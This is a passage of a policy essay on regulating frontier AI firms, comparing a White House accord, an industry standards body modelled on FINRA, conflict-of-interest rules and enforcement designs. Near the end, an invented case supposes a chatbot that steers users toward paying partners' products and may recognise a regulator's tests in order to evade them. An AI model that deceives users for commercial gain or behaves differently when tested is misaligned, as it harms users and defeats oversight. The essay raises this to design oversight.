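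李 reports that possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's AI testing centre. Both know the subject well, but an authority that certifies auditors might have to judge METR and its competitors, and Christiano would be advising a body that sets standards for OpenAI. The working group hadn't yet approached some of the people on its list, so Barnes and Christiano might not take posts.

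The White House accord is further along, because six companies have signed it. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI agreed on four layers of control. Each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
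- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Nadella attended the meeting but didn't sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The National Law Review notes that it names no agency to supervise compliance, sets no penalties, doesn't define what counts as an independent auditor and doesn't require anyone to publish the audits.

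The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, with minimum internal standards for those controls due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

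This leaves four weeks to hire an auditor. California's register of AI auditors won't be ready by then, and the Standards Authority's certification scheme probably won't be either. The companies will therefore choose the first auditors themselves, before anyone has set a standard for the job.

Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI efforts in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, also backed a set of principles that King Charles launched on 4 December. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles aren't designed to shape future regulation.

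### Could anyone enforce the accord?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, repeats an argument that this makes the accord partly enforceable, because the FTC could punish a company that broke its public promises. The text reads like a promise, since the companies call the controls and audits "critical" and say they are committed to them whether or not the law requires them, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

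The argument works better for the December deadlines than for the accord itself. An investigator can easily establish whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December, but would find it much harder to judge whether its controls are "robust", and Cato itself asks who would decide. The FTC would also have to show that the broken promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. For a first offence of this kind, the FTC can usually obtain an order but not a fine. A company that openly withdrew from the accord would be hard to accuse of deception afterwards.

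Cato also worries about the opposite danger, that officials could punish a company they disliked with little need to justify it, because the accord doesn't limit what the government may do to a company that falls short. Clear rules here would protect the companies as well as the public.

### How FINRA works

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses individual brokers and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

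American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to be a member of FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. FINRA can also fine or suspend firms and individuals. Its board must have more public governors, who come from outside the industry, than industry representatives. The SEC has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

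FINRA uses both principles and detailed rules. One rule requires members to observe "high standards of commercial honor". Others cover specific conflicts of interest. A firm's investment bankers may not supervise the analysts who publish research on the firm's clients, or influence their pay, because the bankers would profit from a flattering report. Brokers must also tell their firms about outside business activities.

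Both of those rules have obvious equivalents for AI. The first would stop the people responsible for a launch from setting the pay of the people who test the model. The second would make executives declare their outside interests, such as Altman's stake in Helion. Neither Hassabis's essay nor the accord mentions either idea, although they would be among the easiest parts of FINRA to copy.

### FINRA's record

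Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. Whistleblowers have said that FINRA does little about problem brokers at the largest firms. Brad Bennett, who used to run FINRA's enforcement department, has also criticised it, saying that its fines are too low. In his view, some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply.

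Kahn also cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's newer power to label a high-risk firm "restricted" to warn investors away. FINRA labeled no firms in the first year it had this power, whereas SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label. SLCG advises on securities litigation, so it may gain from disputes with brokers, and it had only public information. Some firms might also have dismissed their worst brokers to avoid the label, in which case the power would have worked without being used. But firms won't fear a sanction for long if the regulator never uses it.

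This suggests that compulsory membership, a public majority on the board and SEC supervision haven't been enough to remove doubts about whether FINRA puts investors or brokers first. The AI plans include only some of those safeguards. However, this doesn't show that a government agency would have done better with the same brokers.

| Feature of FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Standards Authority | White House accord |
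|---|---|---|---|
| Firms must take part | Only after a voluntary period | Membership rules undecided | No |
| Outsiders hold most board seats | Some outsiders, but no promised majority | Not announced | No joint board, only a committee of each company's own board |
| Detailed rules | For tests, with other good practices only encouraged | Planned | Few, apart from the December deadlines |
| Punishments | No access to the US market for models that fail, once tests are compulsory | Not announced | None |
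| A government agency supervises | Yes | No | No |

The White House's stalled plan would have kept the SEC's supervision. Amodei's plan drops self-regulation but would still compel firms to comply. The Standards Authority, the version closest to being built, cites FINRA as a model but has so far adopted few of its powers.

### Speed, expertise and shared tests

The best argument for an industry body, already made for private verifiers, is that it could hire scarce experts and improve its methods faster than a government agency. Under Hassabis's plan, the body could replace a useless test at its next quarterly review. Amodei complains that Congress, by contrast, may take several years to act.

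The government has struggled to keep even its small testing centre stable. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the administration had dropped its first choice for the job because he used to work for Anthropic. That decision avoided one conflict of interest but deprived the centre of an expert, and a private body could afford to hire several such experts.

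Shared tests would also weaken the pressure to launch before competitors do. Suppose that, of the $50 million a delay cost a firm in an earlier illustration, $40 million came from customers moving to competitors. If every frontier firm had to wait the same 30 days, the cost would fall to about $10 million, and the firm's commercial interest would conflict less with caution. Hassabis also wants his standards body to be able to coordinate a wider slowdown if the firms and the government considered one necessary.

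An industry-funded standards body can police its members only if every serious competitor takes part. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, points out that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee succeeded because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them. A voluntary scheme, he says, produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepts a voluntary start for practical reasons but wants a clear timetable for making the scheme compulsory.

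### Three members instead of three thousand

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. If a typical member stopped paying, FINRA would lose little revenue, and the firm would have to leave the securities business. Suppose the Standards Authority had a budget of $300 million, funded equally by its three founders. Any one of them could leave, taking away $100 million, and still sell AI models. The authority's staff would know this when deciding whether to fail that company's next model.

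A small standards body is likely to be better at policing its worst member than at raising everyone's standards. Google gains if a test holds up OpenAI's launch, so rival founders may be keen to catch a firm that falls below the common standard. They have much less reason to object to something they all do. If all three founders paid their safety testers partly in company shares, for instance, none would have an interest in banning the practice.

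The authority might also be too strict with outsiders. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first round of assessments, but that the authority's standards could apply to them later. By then the founders would have written the tests. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the American labs in September of forming a "cartel". He competes with them, but his question about whose interests the rules protect is fair for any standard that three companies write for an industry.

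Independent board members would help, but a simple majority of them may not be enough. On a board with six outsiders and five industry members, the industry needs to win over only one outsider to win a vote. That person might hope for a job at a lab, or have invested in one since joining the board. Three American policy experts call this problem "composition drift", in which the board keeps its official majority of public representatives while their interests gradually change.

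### Splitting up the job

The experts Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose an alternative in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. They would divide the work into three parts and fund each differently.

Under one proposal, industry would not fund *specifications*, which define what counts as safe and properly tested. Its money would go to *infrastructure*, the shared software and equipment for running tests, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons. Public-interest institutions would carry out the *evaluations*. For example, the research organisation RAND, which has experience with classified work, could team up with a civil-liberties group.

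This division limits the companies' funding to work where it can do the least harm, since a lab that pays for a testing platform gets little say over whether its model passes. However, the platform's builders could still make some tests easier to run than others, so the evaluators would need the right to change the platform.

Nguyen and colleagues would also have each lab promise both funding and access to its models, including those it uses only internally, in a single agreement lasting several years. The lab then couldn't quietly withdraw either one after a bad result. This deals with the main weakness of a three-member authority, its dependence on each member, without needing 3,000 members. They add that the body should approve a firm's testing process and continuous monitoring instead of certifying a model on a single day, because models change and the science of measuring them is immature.

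The plan is less clear about who would provide the neutral funding. Congress is the obvious source, but it has been slow to act on AI, and charities that could afford it may also have ties to the industry. Coordinating three sets of institutions would also take time, which an industry body is supposed to save. Neutral funding should probably start with specifications, since writing standards costs far less than running large tests.

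### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2019, Meta launched an independent Oversight Board, which it funds, to review its decisions to remove or keep posts. The Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions on whether particular posts stay up. It has also made over 300 recommendations, and by the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part.

These figures come from *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). Yoshino and Lemos are members of the Board, so they have an interest in its reputation. They call it a work in progress. The 75% figure counts small concessions and complete changes alike, and the Board may have avoided recommendations that Meta was sure to refuse. An outsider would want to know how many of the adopted recommendations cost Meta money.

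Yoshino and Lemos recommend a similar body for AI firms, with funding that the company can't take back, fixed terms for members, and published reasons for every decision. The company would have to reply in public, even to advice it was free to reject. These conditions seem sensible for the Standards Authority as well. Published reasons would be especially useful because they would let outsiders see whether a founder's model had passed a test that a competitor's had failed.

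Meta's Oversight Board can make the company restore a post, but it can only advise on the policies behind thousands of similar decisions. An AI oversight board with the same powers could order a firm to correct one harmful answer, but the firm could ignore its advice to delay a model's release.

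## Can principles and detailed rules be combined?

Few of the schemes described so far rely only on principles or only on detailed rules. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, for example, combines a detailed rule with a principle. The harder problem is choosing which duties to fix in advance, which to leave open and when to change them.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest answer for frontier AI. It recommends starting with principles under close supervision and turning them into rules as knowledge improves. The argument is strong for model release decisions but much weaker for officers' investments and auditors' independence, where governments have had workable rules for decades.

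### Principles first, rules later

Legislators would begin by giving developers broad duties, such as reducing the risks from their systems to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how each developer met them. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Meanwhile, the government would urgently build up a staff who could judge a safety case without outside help. As good practice became clearer, more of it would be written into rules.

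Schuett and colleagues don't want one level of detail for a whole law. They ask two questions about each duty.

| Question | What to consider |
|---|---|
| How specific should the duty be at most? | How well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what conduct would reduce it, how much certainty matters, and how far firms' interests match the public's |
| Who should make it specific: the legislature, a regulator or a standards body? | Who has the expertise and information, how often the duty will need updating, whose interests match the law's purpose, and whether the higher body can supervise the lower one |

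Schuett and colleagues then work through nine safety practices and reach very different conclusions about them. One practice is a policy on "responsible capability scaling", in which the developer says in advance which dangerous abilities would require extra safeguards, tests its models for them, and promises to pause if it can't put the safeguards in place. The researchers would keep this duty abstract for now, because experts disagreed about which safeguards were adequate and there was no settled way to test models. Most of the expertise was inside the companies, so regulators would start by supervising the companies' own policies.

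A duty to report information about models, by contrast, could be specific from the start. Governments know roughly what they want to ask, and many developers already publish standard summaries called model cards. Firms also have commercial reasons to withhold information. The regulator could write the list of required information itself, since regulators routinely collect information and industry has more influence over standards bodies than over regulators.

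California's SB 53 looks much like this combination, but without the close oversight. By contrast, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it hasn't specified, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group ARI. Firms therefore face close federal oversight without a published duty.

Regulation can also move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulators started with detailed rules, which proved burdensome and didn't prevent the Three Mile Island accident. They began moving towards principles in the 1990s. They could start with rules because the US military had developed the technology, so officials knew more about it than the industry did, an advantage AI regulators don't have.

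The regulator might also never write the later rules, or might write weak ones. A firm that expects its current practice to become the rule has a reason to keep that practice modest, which is the problem of strategic delay again. A legislature could reduce this risk by setting a date by which the regulator must either write a rule or explain publicly why it is still too early.

### Do the assumptions hold for conflicts of interest?

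The proposal rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of them is wrong. They were writing about AI safety in general. The table shows how well each assumption holds for two conflicts of interest, an officer's private stake and commercial pressure to release a model.

| Assumption | An officer's stake in a supplier | Commercial pressure on a release |
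|---|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | No, the temptation is much the same whatever the supplier sells | Partly, since the pressure is familiar but its possible consequences change with each model |
| Safety practices are still new | No, recusal and divestment are old | Partly, since separating pay from launches is old but testing frontier models is new |
| Developers are best placed to improve the practices | No, other professions and governments have more experience | Yes for tests, no for choosing who decides |
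| Developers' interests differ from the public's | Yes, and the officer's may differ from the firm's too | Yes |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | They need access to records but little technical expertise | Yes |
| Regulators are better at judging practices than at writing rules | No, they can adapt an existing rule | Probably, although the FSA judged Northern Rock badly |
| Developers can cope with uncertainty | The firm can, but an officer facing a personal penalty may struggle | Yes, for the largest firms |

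Schuett and colleagues admit that the assumption about interests could favour either design. Firms with the wrong incentives may interpret a principle to suit themselves, but they may also look for loopholes in a rule.

The person who interprets a principle may be the one with the conflict of interest. That is a good reason to set in advance who may take part in a decision, even when nobody can yet specify what the decision should be. A law could therefore combine a detailed rule about who approves a release with a principle about how safe the model must be.

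### Old remedies for private interests

American law has a recusal rule that a legislator could adapt. A federal official commits a crime if she participates personally and substantially in a government matter in which she has a financial interest. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicting Financial Interests*, the rule also covers the interests of her spouse, her minor children, any organisation she serves as a director, and anyone with whom she is negotiating about a job. A similar rule for AI firms would cover an executive who sits on a partner company's board but owns no shares in it.

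The rule has no minimum size of interest, but the Office of Government Ethics can exempt interests that are too remote or too small to affect someone's work. The office's *18 U.S.C. § 208* explains this power and also distinguishes an official's holding from their interest, which is how much they could gain or lose from the particular decision. Someone with a large holding may therefore have only a small interest. Most senior officials must also file public financial reports every year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*.

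None of this depends on how a language model works, so a legislature has little reason to wait for the technology to settle.

Critics can reply that people will find ways around any fixed prohibition, as accountants have tried to do. The SEC's *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence* (2022), a statement by staff of its chief accountant, warned that accounting firms were entering increasingly complex business arrangements and that some were restructuring in ways that could undermine their independence.

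An AI executive could similarly exchange his shares in a chip supplier for a loan whose repayments rise with the supplier's sales. A rule about shares would not cover the loan, but a rule about possible gains and losses would. Even that rule might not cover an unwritten understanding that the supplier will invest in his next company. A principle would cover the understanding, but evidence of it might be hard to find.

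Prohibitions can also cover harmless relationships. Suppose an investment fund owns a chain of bakeries and a small software company, and an accounting firm audits the bakeries while advising the software company. The National Law Review describes changes the SEC made in 2020, under which the advice threatens the auditor's independence only if both companies are material to the fund. The SEC had concluded that some technical breaches didn't affect auditors' objectivity.

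Losing scarce experts is a stronger objection to bans on outside evaluators than to recusal by executives. A chief executive can let a colleague negotiate with the supplier and still answer the colleague's technical questions. An AI firm may find it much harder to replace one of the few people who can test a model for biological risks. A waiver would suit such an evaluator, since the regulator could let her help with the tests but not sign the conclusions.

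American officials can get waivers too, and agencies must make many of them public on request, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §208*. But the person who appointed the official usually grants the waiver. If an AI firm copied this, the board could excuse the chief executive it had chosen, so the regulator should grant waivers instead.

Evasion and scarce expertise are therefore good reasons to add a principle and a waiver to a recusal rule, but not to delay writing the rule.

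### A principle with prohibitions beneath it

American rules on auditors combine a general standard with a list of forbidden relationships. Under the standard, the SEC won't accept an auditor as independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor couldn't judge impartially. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) acknowledges that the SEC could not consider every circumstance in advance, so the standard governs whatever the list leaves out. SEC staff call obeying the list "necessary but not sufficient".

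The staff also complained that some firms treated the list as a checklist and ignored the standard. They knew of only four enforcement actions in the previous decade that rested mainly on the standard, all against Ernst & Young. There may be so few because the list catches most bad relationships, but firms are unlikely to worry much about a principle that leads to a case every two or three years. The SEC's staff reduce the uncertainty by advising on real arrangements in advance, provided the firm discloses all the relevant facts.

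A longer list might not help. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, studied nursing home regulation and found that officials don't necessarily enforce precise rules more reliably than vague standards, and that trying to make one part of the law more reliable can make the whole less reliable. An AI law should probably list only the few conflicts that are both common and easy to check.

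### Safe harbours, explanations and expiry dates

A *safe harbour* is conduct that the regulator accepts as compliance. In the EU, for example, a firm that follows certain official standards is presumed to have obeyed the law. Safe harbours work well when the conduct is almost always harmless, such as owning a supplier's shares through a broad index fund.

A safe harbour would be riskier for releases, because a firm could pass the specified tests while knowing about a danger the tests didn't cover. Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, argues that firms are more likely to game a regulator's rewards than those of a competitive market. A safe harbour for releases should therefore not protect a firm that knew its model was dangerous.

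Under a *comply-or-explain* duty, a firm must follow a rule or explain why it hasn't. British listed companies have long followed their corporate governance code on this basis. An AI law might bar anyone whose pay depends on a launch from signing the safety approval. A firm with only one qualified expert could depart from the rule if it told the regulator how else it would guard against bias.

Firms would have to submit the explanation before the release, and the regulator would need the power to reject it. Otherwise, firms could file standard excuses. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on AI companies, warns that compliance can turn into symbolic paperwork when regulators ignore whether organisations have the capacity to meet the requirements.

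An *expiry date* suits a rule that depends on current technology. A required test of cyberattack skills might lapse after two years unless the regulator renewed it. But a firm that disliked the test could then escape it just by delaying the renewal. The firm would gain less from the delay if a broad duty to test adequately remained in force.

Letting regulators amend rules can also keep the rules current. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds itself, whereas SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment.

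### Sanctions that escalate

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes an "enforcement pyramid". The regulator mostly uses persuasion, which forms the base of the pyramid. If a firm resists, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and finally permanent loss of the licence. When the firm cooperates, the regulator becomes lenient again.

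A regulator whose only sanction is drastic is in a weak position, because firms know it will be very reluctant to use it. A government that could only ban a model that millions of people relied on would probably overlook a missing register of interests. If it also had smaller sanctions, it could impose a slightly harsher one each time a firm refused to comply, and the firm would gain less by stalling.

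Ayres and Braithwaite also expect a regulator with severe powers to need them rarely. Research on 96 Australian agencies identified a group that had enormous powers, such as the power to take over a bank, but hardly ever used them. But the data couldn't show whether those agencies achieved more than the others.

Severe penalties may matter less than a good chance of detection. Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of small organisations for *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, a study of nursing-home regulation. They found some evidence that executives complied more when they thought detection was likely, but none that severe penalties made a difference. Frontier AI firms are very different from nursing homes, but their regulator would also need to know about a decision before it could escalate against it.

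With a dangerous release only days away, the regulator would have to start higher up the pyramid, with an order to wait.

The book also describes *enforced self-regulation*, in which firms write their own rules and the government approves and enforces them. California can enforce the safety frameworks that firms write, but no official has to approve them first. Requiring approval would make it harder for a firm to promise very little.

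Ayres and Braithwaite recognise that a cooperative regulator risks capture, so they would give citizens' groups a role in the process. To oversee an AI firm, those groups might need access to confidential test results. Outside experts could examine the results for them under a confidentiality agreement.

### Regulating the firm or the model?

A hybrid law would also need a test for which developers it covers. SB 53 uses the amount of computation a developer used to train its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base coverage mainly on characteristics of the firm. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They estimated that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems.

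They argue that training computation is a poor guide to a model's abilities. OpenAI's small o1-mini model, released in 2024, outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding, yet was almost certainly below SB 53's threshold. Firms and officials could also disagree about whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to create artificial training data.

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a report on a 2023 workshop, describes computation more favourably, as relatively easy to define, measure and verify. This view was more convincing when developers used nearly all their computation in one long initial training run.

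The case for covering the firm is even stronger for conflicts of interest, because a chief executive's investments and a launch bonus aren't properties of any model. Covering the firm also gives it less reason to call a new model an update. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a firm could report at regular intervals and before any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whatever it calls the product. They also mention, but don't endorse, independent auditors for the riskiest decisions and a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board.

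A firm might try to split its spending between several companies, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and the split would be easy to spot among so few firms. Smaller developers are a more serious problem, since one of them might release a dangerous model while spending far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. But a recusal rule costs little to follow, so a legislature could apply it to much smaller developers than those it requires to run expensive tests.

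### Four invented cases

Suppose three countries regulate the same AI firm. The first has a regulator with strong powers but only one rule, the principle that private and commercial interests must not distort the firm's judgments. The second has only a detailed code. The third combines the principle with a detailed code and has a regulator as strong as the first country's.

In the first case, the chief executive owns 8% of a battery company and wants the AI firm to buy $400 million of batteries from it. The code bars officers from proposing, discussing or voting on a deal with any company whose shares they own. The hybrid adds the principle to the code and lets the regulator grant waivers.

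| Design | What must the regulator know? | What could the firm evade? | Who carries the cost of error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Whether the firm would have chosen these batteries anyway | Little on paper, but it could defend the deal for months as good business | The firm's investors, if it overpays |
| Code | What he owns and what part he played | The ban, if he holds his interest as a loan | Investors if he disguises his stake, or the firm if a trivial stake keeps him out |
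| Hybrid | The same records, and his reasons if something looks odd | Only what it can keep secret | Mainly the executive, who must step aside or seek a waiver when in doubt |

The code alone would be enough for most such cases. The principle is useful mainly against disguised stakes, so the regulator would seldom have to investigate anyone's motives.

In the second case, the firm plans to sell $20 billion of new shares on 1 June. Its testers ask for three more weeks, but its release committee approves the model on 20 May. The code requires two weeks of testing and bars shareholders from signing the approval, and the firm has complied. The hybrid keeps both rules and also requires the firm to report its testers' objections and any share sale planned within 90 days of the release. The regulator can then order a delay if it has serious doubts about the tests.

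| Design | What must the regulator know? | What could the firm evade? | Who carries the cost of error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Whether the share sale influenced the approval | Blame, by saying the testers were too cautious | The public, if the regulator can't establish the influence in time |
| Code | Dates, signatures and shareholdings | The purpose of the ban, by choosing signers who owe their jobs to shareholders | The public, if two weeks wasn't long enough |
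| Hybrid | Whether the tests were good enough | The reporting duty, by discouraging written objections | The firm if the delay was unnecessary, or the public if the regulator misjudges the tests |

Under the hybrid, the regulator doesn't have to prove why the committee approved the model. The firm could avoid reporting the share sale by moving it to the 91st day, but the delay would also reduce the sale's pressure on the release decision. The regulator still needs enough expertise to judge the tests. Without it, the hybrid may protect the public little better than the code does.

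In the third case, the firm can hire any of three evaluators and picks the one that has never recommended a delay. Under the code, the state assigns an evaluator at random and forbids financial ties with the firm. The hybrid adds a broad duty to give the evaluator the access she needs, and lets the firm hire a second evaluator.

| Design | What must the regulator know? | What could the firm evade? | Who carries the cost of error? |
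|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Whether the firm chose her because she was lenient | Suspicion, by pointing to her price and experience | The public, if she misses a danger |
| Code | The assignment and any financial ties | Close scrutiny, by giving her too little time or a weaker version of the model | The public if access is poor, or the firm if the evaluator is |
| Hybrid | Also what access the firm's own testers had | Only what it can hide from both the evaluator and the regulator | The firm pays for a second opinion, but the public still bears any danger that both evaluators miss |

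The pollution audits in Gujarat support a fixed rule about who chooses the evaluator. The evaluator's access is harder to specify, because a list of the tools and data she needs could go out of date with the next model, so it makes sense to leave access as a principle.

In the last case, a user asks the firm's chatbot to recommend running shoes. A partner pays the firm 5% of each sale, and the chatbot recommends the partner's shoes unusually often. The code requires labels on paid recommendations and forbids training on sponsors' payments. But the firm trained the chatbot to recommend products that people buy through the firm's checkout, which only partners can use. The chatbot may therefore have learned to favour partners even though its training data contains no record of payments. The hybrid keeps the code's rules and adds a duty to recommend what suits the user, which the regulator checks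 with its own tests.

| Design | What must the regulator know? | What could the firm evade? | Who carries the cost of error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | What a fair adviser would have recommended in thousands of conversations | A finding of bias, by arguing about what suits each user | Users, who each lose a little and may never notice |
| Code | The labels and training records | The training ban, by using checkout sales in place of payments | Users, if the code misses the substitute |
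| Hybrid | The training records and the results of its own tests | The tests, if the chatbot can recognise them | The firm if it must change harmless recommendations, or users if the tests miss a bias |

Officials couldn't read enough conversations to enforce the duty by themselves. AI models could help, but *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) found that AI judges were poorly calibrated and open to gaming in regulatory work. An official could use them to flag suspicious recommendations and judge those herself. The law could also shift the burden of proof, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does. Once tests showed that the chatbot favoured partners' products, the firm would have to show that those products suited its users better.
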